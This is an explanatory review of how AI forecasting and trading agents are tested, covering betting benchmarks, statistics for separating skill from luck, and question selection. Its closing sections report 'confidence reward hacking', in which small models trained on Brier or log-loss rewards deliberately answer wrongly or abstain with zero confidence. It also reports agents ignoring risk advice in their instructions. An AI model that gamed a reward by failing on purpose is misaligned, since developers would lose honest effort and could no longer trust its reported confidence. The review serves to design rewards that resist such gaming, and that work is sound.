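The forecasts were poor, with an average Brier score of 0.329 on settled events, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The largest claimed edges did the most harm because, when stakes rose in proportion to the edge, most of the money went on the forecasts that differed most from the market, and many of those were badly wrong. Claude's forecast for Burnley had the same fault.

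The full filter rejected trades when the market data was out of date, the system's confidence was low, too few contracts were on offer, or too much money was already riding on the same event. The system also ranked trades by how soon they would pay out, because money in an open position can't be used elsewhere. For a probability *p*, a price *q* and *T* days until the event settles, the ranking score is

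(*p*/*q* − 1) × 30 / *T*, with *T* set to at least 1.

The ranking uses expected profit per dollar for each month the money is tied up, so a contract with an expected profit of 5% in a week ranks above one with 20% in six months.

Code outside the language model limited the size of each trade, of related trades and of total exposure. Such limits matter when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the system estimated an 82% chance that the price of crude oil would stay below $100 until the end of the month, while the market price implied 34.6%. Full Kelly would have put 72.5% of the bankroll on that one bet, and quarter Kelly would still have put 18.1% on it.

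Filtering reduced the loss from 10.7% to 4.7%, and changing the stakes on the same 42 trades turned the loss into a profit. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that stake size alone can change the result. But Wang and colleagues didn't test Kelly stakes on the unfiltered trades, or stakes proportional to edge on the filtered ones, so we can't tell how much the profit depended on combining the filter with the new stakes.

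The intervals are also probably too narrow, because Wang and colleagues resampled the trades as if they were independent, although several archived forecasts concerned different price levels for the same commodity. When they added 90 trades from an earlier period, for a total of 132, flat $10 stakes returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. That larger set couldn't test the staking rule, because the earlier trades came from an account about a hundred times the size. The evidence for quarter-Kelly stakes therefore comes from the other 42 trades, which were chosen by a system whose designers also wrote the rule.

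### Live markets

Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), tests forecasts on live events without letting the models trade. The researchers collected 1,367 events from prediction markets, each with one or more yes-or-no questions. They gave every model the same news summaries and current market prices, and asked for a probability for each question. They scored the probabilities for accuracy and calibration, and calculated what bets based on them would have earned. Because the models don't choose the stakes, a poor return reflects either their probabilities or the benchmark's betting rule.

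The abstract describes the models' market returns as "promising", but according to Wang and colleagues' summary, leading models matched the market on the quality of their probabilities and still didn't break even. This can happen because a model that stays close to the market price it sees can score well yet have little edge to bet on. Yang and colleagues also found that the models took in new information more slowly than the markets did as events drew near. A model would therefore be most likely to disagree with the price when the price reflected more information than the model's own forecast.

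*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six models $10,000 in real money to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could search the web, keep notes, and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, with returns from −16.0% to −30.8% and an average of −22.6%.

Four weeks into the test, the same models began trading on Polymarket as well, where they lost an average of only 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a platform's design strongly affects which models succeed. On Kalshi the agents had to choose from 29 kinds of market, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. But the Polymarket period was only half as long and covered different events. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 6.02% on Polymarket after placing no trades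 on Kalshi, but that was with simulated money over three days.

Prediction Arena can't separate forecasting from staking as well as the World Cup test can, because its agents submit trades and don't have to state probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that the models differed mainly in how accurate their first predictions were and how well they profited from the accurate ones, and that the amount of research an agent did was unrelated to its results. These comparisons are rough because they cover only six models. The way accounts are valued also puts frequent traders at a disadvantage. Each open position is valued at the price the agent could sell it for immediately, so a contract bought for 52 cents when the highest bid is 50 cents immediately shows a 2-cent loss.

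None of the six agents went bankrupt, partly because they could not put more than 15% of their account into one market. According to Wang and colleagues, such limits, written into the software, were the only risk controls that held. The agents often ignored advice about risk in their instructions. KellyBench had no such cap, so a single faulty command could stake almost all of an agent's money.

### Forecasting and staking as separate abilities

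The tests differ in which decisions they leave to the agent, and that determines what a loss can reveal.

| Test | Who sets the probabilities | Who chooses the bets | Who sets the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KellyBench | Agent, usually through code it writes | Agent, at least one per matchday | Agent |
| World Cup | Agent | Agent | Agent, up to $100 per match |
| *Beyond Forecasting* | Fixed archive | Five rules | Five rules |
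| Prophet Arena | Agent | Benchmark | Benchmark |
| Prediction Arena | Agent, but not recorded as numbers | Agent | Agent, up to 15% of the account per market |

Forecasting and staking can change independently. The same archived forecasts lost 55.5% under one trading rule and gained 15.9% under another. At the World Cup, forecasts with almost equal scores led to returns 28 percentage points apart. "Staking" here includes both choosing which bets to make and sizing them, and the choice of bets mattered at least as much as their size. Claude's World Cup loss came mainly from its choice of underdogs, while the final step in the archived replay changed only the stakes.

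Bad staking can ruin an excellent forecaster. If no bet on offer is worth more than its price, though, good staking can't create an edge, and the best it can do is keep the stakes near zero, as GPT-5.4 did with its penny bets.

Forecasting and staking abilities are less clearly independent across models. On KellyBench, the models with the largest gaps in log loss also had the worst returns, in the same order, and they made many of the worst staking errors. A general ability to carry out a long task without mistakes could explain both, but five models are too few to tell.

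Training a model to forecast more accurately doesn't necessarily make it a better trader. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) in which a fixed rule converted a model's predictions into trades. Training for accuracy made the predictions right more often but could worsen returns, and the most accurate agent lost 14.8%. Since the trading rule never changed, the agent must have gained its accuracy on predictions that earned little and lost money on those with a larger effect on returns.

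A direct test would combine each model's probabilities with every other model's method of choosing and sizing bets. If Claude's World Cup probabilities made money with Grok's method, and Grok's probabilities lost money with Claude's method, the problem would be how Claude bets. Ding and colleagues have published every probability, stake and price from the tournament, so other researchers could run at least a rough version of this test.

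## How can skill be told apart from luck and from a choice of easy questions?

In most of the betting tests, an agent's profit or loss came from roughly 40 to 200 bets, few enough that luck alone can produce large gains or losses. The number of bets needed to tell skill from luck depends mainly on the size of the agent's edge.

### How many bets are enough?

Suppose an agent bets at even odds with a 0.6 chance of winning and stakes 20% of its bankroll, the full Kelly amount. A win adds 0.182 to the logarithm of its bankroll and a loss subtracts 0.223. The average change is 0.0201 per bet, with a standard deviation of 0.199. Over *n* bets, chance typically moves the average by one standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. A common standard of evidence is an average two standard errors above zero, which requires

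*n* = (2 × 0.199 / 0.0201)² ≈ 390 bets.

With a 0.52 chance of winning and a stake of 4%, the same calculation gives about 10,000 bets. Near even odds, the number of bets is roughly 4/*δ*², where *δ* is the true probability minus 0.5, so halving *δ* quadruples the number.

| True chance of winning at even odds | Bets to show a win rate above 50% | Bets to show positive log growth at full Kelly stakes |
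|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 390 |
| 0.55 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.52 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Showing that an agent wins more often than the odds imply takes about a quarter as many bets as showing that its bankroll tends to grow. An agent that stakes 20% of its bankroll on each even-odds bet has to win 55% of the time to keep its bankroll level. If it wins 60% of the time, showing growth requires distinguishing 60% from 55%, while showing an edge requires distinguishing 60% from only 50%.

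All these figures assume average luck. After 390 bets, an agent with a true 0.6 chance of winning each bet has only about an even chance of a result at least two standard errors above zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 790 bets.

### Bets that share their luck

The calculation also assumes each bet is independent. Five runs of an agent on one football season, as in KellyBench, provide less evidence than runs on five different seasons, because all five depend on the same match results. If favourites happened to do well that year, a strategy of backing favourites will look good in every run. Suppose half of the variance in an agent's return comes from the season's results and half from the agent's own randomness. Averaging five runs then lowers the variance by 40%, and no number of runs can lower it by more than half.

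Placing many bets on one event causes the same problem. If *n* bets come in groups of *k*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the bets provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent bets. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 390 bets provide about as much evidence as 71 independent bets.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's panel of top human forecasters with market prices on 16 US Senate races. The panel's average Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101. The panel had given the Democrats a higher chance than the market in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, and they won all four. A single national swing towards the Democrats would help explain all four results, so the 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated questions would. With so few races, one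 result could also change the lead considerably. The scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, and a Republican win there would have widened the panel's lead from 0.015 to 0.022.

### The best of many agents

Suppose 128 agents with no skill each stake all their money on seven fair coin flips in a row, at even odds. Each has a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven, so on average one agent finishes with 128 times its money and the others finish with nothing. The chance that at least one agent wins all seven is 63%. Someone who saw only the winner's record might mistake it for strong evidence of skill, because an unskilled agent picked in advance would match it less than 1% of the time.

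One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tested five ways of organising a group of AI agents on 100 questions from Polymarket. Comparing every pair of set-ups takes ten tests, so the correction lowers a 5% threshold to 0.5%. None of the differences between set-ups was significant at the corrected threshold.

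Another remedy is to test the winners again on new questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how those with the most resources can find skilled forecasters, which is to start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions over six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Some of those picked will have been lucky, but that luck can't help them on new questions.

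### Using a sceptic's bankroll as evidence

Testers often look at results as they arrive, which is another way luck can be mistaken for skill. If a tester runs an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Glenn Shafer's "testing by betting" offers a way around this. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats a person who claims to know the probabilities as offering bets at those odds. A sceptic bets against the claim, and the betting score is the factor by which the sceptic's money grows. A large score is evidence against the claim. The score is also a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results under the forecasts implied by the sceptic's bets divided by their probability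 under the claim.

If the claim is true, every bet is fair and the sceptic's expected wealth never changes. By Ville's inequality, if the sceptic can't go into debt, the chance that their money will ever reach *K* times its starting value is at most 1/*K*. This limit covers the whole history of the bets, so the tester can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, gives people used to p-values a rule of thumb for comparing strength of evidence. A p-value of 5% is roughly equivalent to a betting score of 3.2, and a p-value of 1% to a score of 10. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 1%, however, the tester has to wait for a score of 20 or 100.

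A trading agent is already a sceptic of this kind, because it bets against the claim that market prices are correct. If its bankroll grows to 20 times its initial size at fair odds, the tester can reject that claim at the 5% level. With even odds and full Kelly stakes, an agent that has a 60% chance of winning each bet needs about 150 bets on average to reach that size, and an agent with a 52% chance needs about 3,700.

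The betting score can also be adjusted for picking out the best of many agents. A sceptic could have divided a starting sum equally among all 128 coin-flippers, so the average of their scores is a valid score too. If one agent ends with 128 times its money and the rest have nothing, the average is 1, which is no evidence of skill. The adjustment works only if the tester knows how many agents took part.

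### Turning $35 into $2 million

Some companies have reported gains from AI trading far larger than the coin-flip winner's. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recounts that the founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander believes both reports but acknowledges that the second result could be luck.

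Luck alone probably doesn't explain Preseen's gain. At fair odds, a trader with no edge has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance (35/2,000,000) of ever turning $35 into $2 million, and Kalshi's fees make the chance smaller. Even if 1,000 similar projects had each started with $35 and all the others had lost everything, the combined $35,000 would have grown 57-fold. The 1 in 57,000 bound holds only if $35 was the account's starting balance, not a low point picked afterwards.

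The size of the gain is a less reliable guide to the AI's skill. An agent with a 0.6 chance of winning each bet at even odds would typically multiply its money by 57,000 after about 540 full Kelly bets. But over that many bets, one standard deviation of luck changes the final bankroll by a factor of about 100. An equally skilled agent with somewhat worse luck would have finished with about $20,000.

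FutureSearch's result is harder to judge without knowing how long the record is and how much the portfolio's returns vary. If the yearly return had a standard deviation of 15%, about one in 20 unskilled funds would beat the market by 25% or more in a given year.

Forecasting contests provide separate evidence of skill because they involve no stakes. Preseen's two bots came second and fifth out of 173 in a spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that it also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The trading gains therefore probably reflect both skill and luck.

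### Comparing two forecasters over time

Betting scores can also show whether one forecaster is better than another. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, take the difference between two forecasters' scores on each event and track its average as results arrive. They surround the average with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each time, that with 95% probability all contain the true average at that time. These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals, whose guarantee holds only for a single time chosen in advance.

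This method tests whether one forecaster has been better on average so far, and it allows the forecasters' skill and the difficulty of the events to change over time. Some earlier methods test whether one forecaster has been at least as good on every event, which is rarely plausible for two unrelated forecasters.

Choe and Ramdas compared betting odds with the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a statistics website, on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were the better forecasts, but the evidence became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. A tester comparing two good AI forecasters could face a similar wait. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to many forecasters by continually updating the set of those that could still be the best.

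### Measuring an edge over the market

Comparing a forecaster with the market's own forecast removes most of the effect of question difficulty. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, do this with forecasts on Polymarket questions. Agents commit to their probabilities before a deadline and reveal them afterwards, so they can't copy one another. If an agent states probability *s*, the market price is *m*, and *Z* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the agent's Alpha Score is

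(*m* − *Z*)² − (*s* − *Z*)²,

which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the true probability is *p*, the expected Alpha Score is (*m* − *p*)² − (*s* − *p*)², which is positive when the agent is closer to the truth than the market is. The variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*)(*m* − *s*)². An agent that copies the market price scores exactly zero every time, so the questions on which it agrees with the market provide no evidence about its skill.

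Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge, using a one-sided 5% test. They assume events have an even chance of happening and the agent's forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points. Detecting an average Alpha Score of 0.05 takes 56 forecasts, 0.02 takes about 350, and 0.01 takes 1,392.

The number of forecasts needed depends on the assumed 15-point disagreement. If the agent's probabilities are exactly right, its expected Alpha Score is the square of its distance from the market, which is 0.0225 at 15 points. An agent with an expected score of 0.01 at that distance is therefore only partly right when it disagrees. An agent that is exactly right but disagrees by only 10 points has the same expected score but needs fewer forecasts, about 620, because its results vary less.

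The leaderboard uses the names of real models, but its results are simulated and aren't evidence about those models. The simulation does show how hard it is to detect a small edge. Three simulated agents with access to better information than the market averaged an edge of 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 forecasts, but none of these averages was statistically distinguishable from zero. Detecting an edge of 0.003 to 0.008 would take between 2,200 and 15,500 forecasts. These numbers assume independent questions, and several questions about one election would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

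### When forecasters choose their questions

A large sample doesn't help if the agent picked easy questions. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, argue that people choose questions they find easy or know something about, which typically makes them look more expert than they are. Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which more than 4,300 people chose from over 300 events, and about 66% of possible forecasts were missing.

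In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) modeled forecasting ability using both people's forecasts and their choices of which questions to answer. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and the choices provided information about ability beyond what the forecasts provided.

That finding may not apply to AI agents. A person who answers many questions may be unusually motivated, but an AI agent may answer many only because its operator pays for the computation. A tester who treated a high answer rate as a sign of skill would also mark down an agent that abstains for good reason.

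### Four remedies

The table below compares agent A with a copy that has the same answers and beliefs but skips the hard tasks, on which A has a 50% chance of being right. Both are compared with agent C, which states 0.7 confidence on every task. The leads over C are differences in Brier score.

| Scoring method | A, answering everything | A, skipping the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, tasks answered | 0.170 | 0.090 |
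| Brier score, only tasks both answered | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Lead over C, per task answered | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Lead over C, per task offered | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Brier score, with 0.5 as the default for skipped tasks | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Brier score, with 0.7 as the default for skipped tasks | 0.170 | 0.190 |

The tester can require every agent to answer every question in the same set. This allows a fair comparison of their forecasts, but the test no longer measures how well they decide when to abstain. An agent with good reason to abstain can still give a probability of 0.5, but it has no equivalent option when the task is to take an irreversible action.

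The tester can instead let agents skip questions and score only the questions that all of them answered. An agent then loses nothing by abstaining, but it gets no credit for avoiding a likely error. The shared set also shrinks quickly as more agents join. If each forecaster answered a random 34% of 300 questions, about the average rate in the Good Judgment Project, five forecasters would share only one or two questions.

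Scoring forecasters relative to one another reduces the advantage of choosing easy questions, because nearly everyone does well on them and a good forecast earns little. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a version that subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the spread of scores. Metaculus uses a peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question and sums to zero across them. If only experts attempt a question, a good forecast may look average.

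When agents are scored relative to one another, the effect of skipping questions depends on whether the tester averages the scores or adds them up. If the scores are averaged, an agent can raise its result by answering only the questions where it expects its largest lead over the others. If they are added up, a skipped question counts as zero, so an agent loses points by skipping any question on which it would have beaten the others' average, even if it was very unsure of the answer. It still gains by skipping questions on which it expects to do worse than the others.

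Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores because a high average over a few questions may be luck. In the spring tournament, FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 questions and came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five.

The tester can fill in a default probability forecast for each skipped question. With a default of 0.5, the copy of A loses nothing by skipping the hard tasks, because it would have stated 0.5 anyway. With a default of 0.7, which is the share of all tasks that A gets right, the copy loses points by skipping them. Under a strictly proper score, an agent that knows the default never expects to gain by abstaining, because it expects its own probability to score at least as well.

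If the default is a market price the agent can't see, abstaining can be the better choice. An agent that knows others are better informed gets the benefit of their forecast when it abstains, and its Alpha Score on that question is zero. This is reasonable if the agent will be able to rely on the market in practice, but it credits the agent with knowledge it doesn't have.

**Adjustment for difficulty.** Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a person with ability *θ* gets a question right is

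1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. Bo and colleagues adapted the method to Brier scores, giving more weight to questions that separate forecasters well. Estimates from the first three years of the Good Judgment Project predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth year better than their earlier average Brier scores did. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* also allows for forecasts made at different times, which matters because most events become easier to predict as they approach.

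The adjustment is fair to an agent that skips questions everyone finds hard, but it can overrate an agent that skips questions that are hard only for itself. If an agent knows little about medicine and skips every medical question, the model estimates the agent's ability from its better subjects and applies that estimate to medicine too. Bo and colleagues treated missing forecasts as missing at random, which is a poor assumption for an agent that abstains when it is unsure. They tested the model mainly on 241 very active forecasters who skipped only 8% of the questions, so selection was less of a problem there.

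### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's regular comparison of AI bots with professional forecasters combines several of these safeguards. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935).

The method is described in more detail in Metaculus's report on the spring season. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is

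100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

and if it doesn't, the same formula uses the probabilities that it won't happen. If the bots say 66% and the professionals say 60%, the bots gain 9.5 points if the event happens and lose 16.3 if it doesn't. The score is 100 times the difference in log loss, so it also has a betting interpretation. A Kelly bettor who used the bots' summer forecasts and bet at prices set by the professionals would have lost about 0.26% of its bankroll per question.

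In the spring, both teams answered the same 99 questions, a random sample of those put to the bots, so neither side could choose easy ones. Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions. Had it used the same 99, any good luck that helped the team get picked would also have raised its score against the professionals. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. But the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half.

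A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to one of about 6 points for the bots. If the true gap were 0.26 points, it would take about 600 times as many questions to put it two standard errors from zero.

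The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of that year (95% interval −28.6 to −11.4) and −1.25 in spring 2026 (interval −4.9 to 2.4). The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

Individual rankings look better for the professionals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, and nine did in the spring. But Metaculus considers these rankings less reliable than the team comparison, because the more individuals it ranks, the greater the chance that one of them ranks too high or too low by luck.

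The spring result also depended on how the comparison counted each question. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. But the average scores were close, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

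## How can an agent game a score built on its stated confidence?

A proper scoring rule gives an agent no reason to misstate its chance of being right. But the agent can lower that chance by deliberately answering badly, and some proper scores reward this. An agent can also look good by never answering, or by stating confidences that are right on average but carry no information about any particular task.

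### Failing on purpose

Suppose a developer trains a model with the negative Brier score as its only reward. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt earns −0.25 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, the highest possible reward. In a July 2026 paper, Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly or abstaining on purpose because a low-confidence failure scores better than an honest attempt.

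Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring responses more common, so if answering "Unknown" with zero confidence outscores most real attempts, training will lead the model to give that answer more often, even if it has no intention to cheat.

Adding one point for a right answer removes the incentive. If the chance of being right is *p*, an honest attempt then earns an average of

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

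An honest attempt then earns 0.25 at even chances, while failing on purpose earns 0, and the reward for an honest attempt rises with ability. Damani and colleagues had proposed this reward earlier. But the bonus has to be large enough relative to the penalty. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty and keeps the bonus at one point, an honest attempt earns *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5, so failing on purpose scores higher.

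### The condition a reward has to meet

Let *R*(*s*) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence *s*, and *W*(*s*) the reward for a wrong one. An honest agent with a true chance *p* can expect

*G*(*p*) = *p* *R*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*W*(*p*).

If *G* falls anywhere as *p* rises, an agent can gain by making itself less accurate. For example, suppose an agent has a 0.4 chance of being right but would score higher with a 0.2 chance. It can give its best answer half the time, give nonsense the other half, and state a confidence of 0.2.

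The slope of *G* has a simple form. Under a proper rule, a small change in the stated confidence makes no difference to the expected reward when the agent is already stating the truth, so those terms cancel and leave

*G*′(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − *W*(*p*).

Greater ability therefore raises an agent's expected reward wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Under a proper rule, *R* never falls and *W* never rises as confidence rises, so *R* − *W* is smallest at the lowest confidence. This gives the theorem of Tan and colleagues, which applies to smooth rewards. An agent never gains by misstating its confidence or failing on purpose if and only if the rule is proper and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence just above zero.

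The table applies the theorem to seven rewards. Under all of them, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Reward | Right answer at near-zero confidence | Honest attempt, *p* = 0.3 | Honest attempt, *p* = 0.5 | Honest attempt, *p* = 0.9 | Failing on purpose pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −1 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 | *p* is below 1 |
| Log loss alone | minus infinity | −0.61 | −0.69 | −0.33 | *p* is below 1 |
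| Log loss, plus 1 if right | minus infinity | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.57 | *p* is below 0.65 |
| Doubled Brier, plus 1 if right | −1 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.72 | *p* is below 0.5 |
| Brier, plus 1 if right | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 | Never |
| BAS formula | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.67 | Never |
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Never |

Accuracy passes only in a weak sense, because it gives the same score whatever confidence the agent states. Log loss fails with any finite bonus, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. In practice, a developer can restrict the range of confidences. In the experiments below, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, and a bonus of about 5.3 points was enough to make honest effort the best policy.

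BAS passes because it adds up points over a range of error penalties, and the points reward effort at every penalty in that range. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes has this form, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

A reward can also favour deliberate failure at confidence levels where a small drop in accuracy would lower the reward. With the doubled Brier penalty, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at any confidence above 0.25. An agent with a 0.4 chance of being right therefore loses reward by becoming slightly less accurate, but gains by failing completely. Tan and colleagues' recipe for making a model give up below a chosen confidence has the same problem. When the recipe is applied to the Brier reward with a one-point bonus and a chosen confidence of 0.25, an honest attempt earns (*p* − 0.25)² and a deliberate failure earns 0.0625. Failing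 then earns more up to a confidence of 0.5, twice the intended threshold.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and HotpotQA, in which the model answers questions from supplied texts. They also made a version of HotpotQA that keeps both relevant texts for easy questions, one for medium questions and neither for hard questions, so the model has to answer the hard questions from memory. They counted an abstention as a wrong answer.

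When log loss or the Brier score was the only reward for content, Qwen 2.5 ended with an accuracy of 0.03% or less at every difficulty level of all four sets. The other two models also collapsed, mostly by abstaining. On the modified HotpotQA, they declined at least 92% of the questions at every level.

Mixed rewards produced selective failure. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 on the modified HotpotQA.

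| Training reward | Accuracy: easy, medium, hard | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier reward with 1 point if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 63%, 43%, 21% | 0.53 | 0.551 | 0.549 | −0.128 |
| Brier alone | 0%, 0%, 0% | – | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Log loss, plus 1 if right | 20%, 6%, 2% | 0.97 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| Doubled Brier, plus 1 if right | 53%, 23%, 10% | 0.89 | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.168 |
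| Brier, plus 1 if right | 63%, 42%, 20% | 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| BAS formula | 61%, 40%, 19% | 0.74 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.199 |

Training with the doubled Brier penalty gave the model about a sixth fewer right answers on the easy questions, and less than half as many on the hard ones, as training for accuracy alone. In the last step of that run, all eight responses to one question were answers like "Unknown" or "Not provided", with zero confidence. All eight responses to another question named the same company, with a confidence of 60 or 70.

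A developer watching overall accuracy could have missed this, because it rose only from 27.9% before the reinforcement learning to 28.6% afterwards. Accuracy on the easy questions rose from 44% to 53%, while accuracy on the medium and hard ones fell.

A user may want the model to give up on a question whose source texts are missing. Under the doubled Brier penalty, giving up scores better when the model has less than a 50% chance of being correct, the same threshold as with an error penalty of 1. Giving up is harmful when the developer wanted the model's best guess with an honest probability attached, or didn't know that the reward contained a threshold.

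Hacking varied across models and datasets. The doubled Brier penalty did almost no damage on BigMath or the original HotpotQA, but on DeepMath-103K both mixed rewards drove Qwen 2.5 to near-zero accuracy. Qwen 3 showed no hacking on DeepMath-103K. Gemma lost no accuracy under the log reward with a bonus but lost a great deal under the doubled Brier penalty, the opposite of what the thresholds would suggest. Tan and colleagues leave the causes open. The outcome may depend on whether a model improves past the threshold before it learns to give up. Qwen 2.5 started at only 16% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, so most of its early attempts would have lost points.

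Rewards that meet the theorem's conditions mostly produced models about as accurate as those trained for accuracy alone. The clearest exception was the BAS formula on DeepMath-103K, where Qwen 2.5 reached 26% accuracy, compared with 42% under accuracy-only training. The theorem describes the best policy under a reward, but training may not find that policy. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence at first favour low-confidence responses, which are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. Falling accuracy does not prove hacking, because two Llama models collapsed during training under both hackable and resistant rewards.

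Confidence reward hacking has occurred in real training runs, but these runs used small models and rewards that the experimenters chose partly to provoke it. The experiments do not show that any commercial model behaves this way.

### Measures that improve when an agent fails

In the table above, the model that answered nothing correctly had the best Brier score and ECE. Among the others, the model trained on log loss with a bonus had by far the highest AUROC, despite an overall accuracy of 9.5%. When a model gives up with zero confidence, its wrong answers are easy to tell from its right ones. The last column, which adds a point for each right answer, ranks the models much more sensibly.

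The same thing happens if agent A deliberately fails all 50 hard tasks, stating zero confidence on each, and answers the easy ones as before.

| Measure | A, honest | A, failing the hard tasks | Does failing improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.45 | No |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.95 | Yes |
| AURC | 0.161 | 0.238 | No |
| E-AURC | 0.111 | 0.047 | Yes |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.16 | No |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.045 | Yes |
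| Log loss | 0.509 | 0.163 | Yes |
| BAS | 0.412 | 0.335 | No |

E-AURC improves because it adjusts for the agent's own error rate, so it forgives the extra errors. AURC and AUGRC still charge for them.

Unlike the Brier score, AURC discourages deliberate failure here but is not proper, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. B, for example, has the same AURC as A. Tan and colleagues make the same criticism of the AURC-based reward that Luo and colleagues used for training, saying that it does not necessarily push a model towards calibrated confidence. To protect against both faults, a reward has to be proper and also give credit for right answers.

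### Never answering

An agent that always abstains makes no errors and, if it states no confidence, leaves nothing for a scoring rule to measure. It also satisfies any limit on the error rate of released answers, so such a limit means little without a minimum coverage.

An agent that never answers scores exactly 0 on a test with an error penalty, which can be a good result if the test is hard. Ravikumar cites an index by Jackson and colleagues with a penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. An agent that never answered would have ranked no lower than fourth.

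Reporting points at several penalties exposes an agent that never answers. That agent earns 0 at penalties of 0, 1 and 4, while Agent A scores above 0 at all three. The two differ mainly at low penalties. At a penalty of 9, A's easy tasks are exactly at the action threshold and its average score is also 0. At any higher penalty, A should itself abstain from everything.

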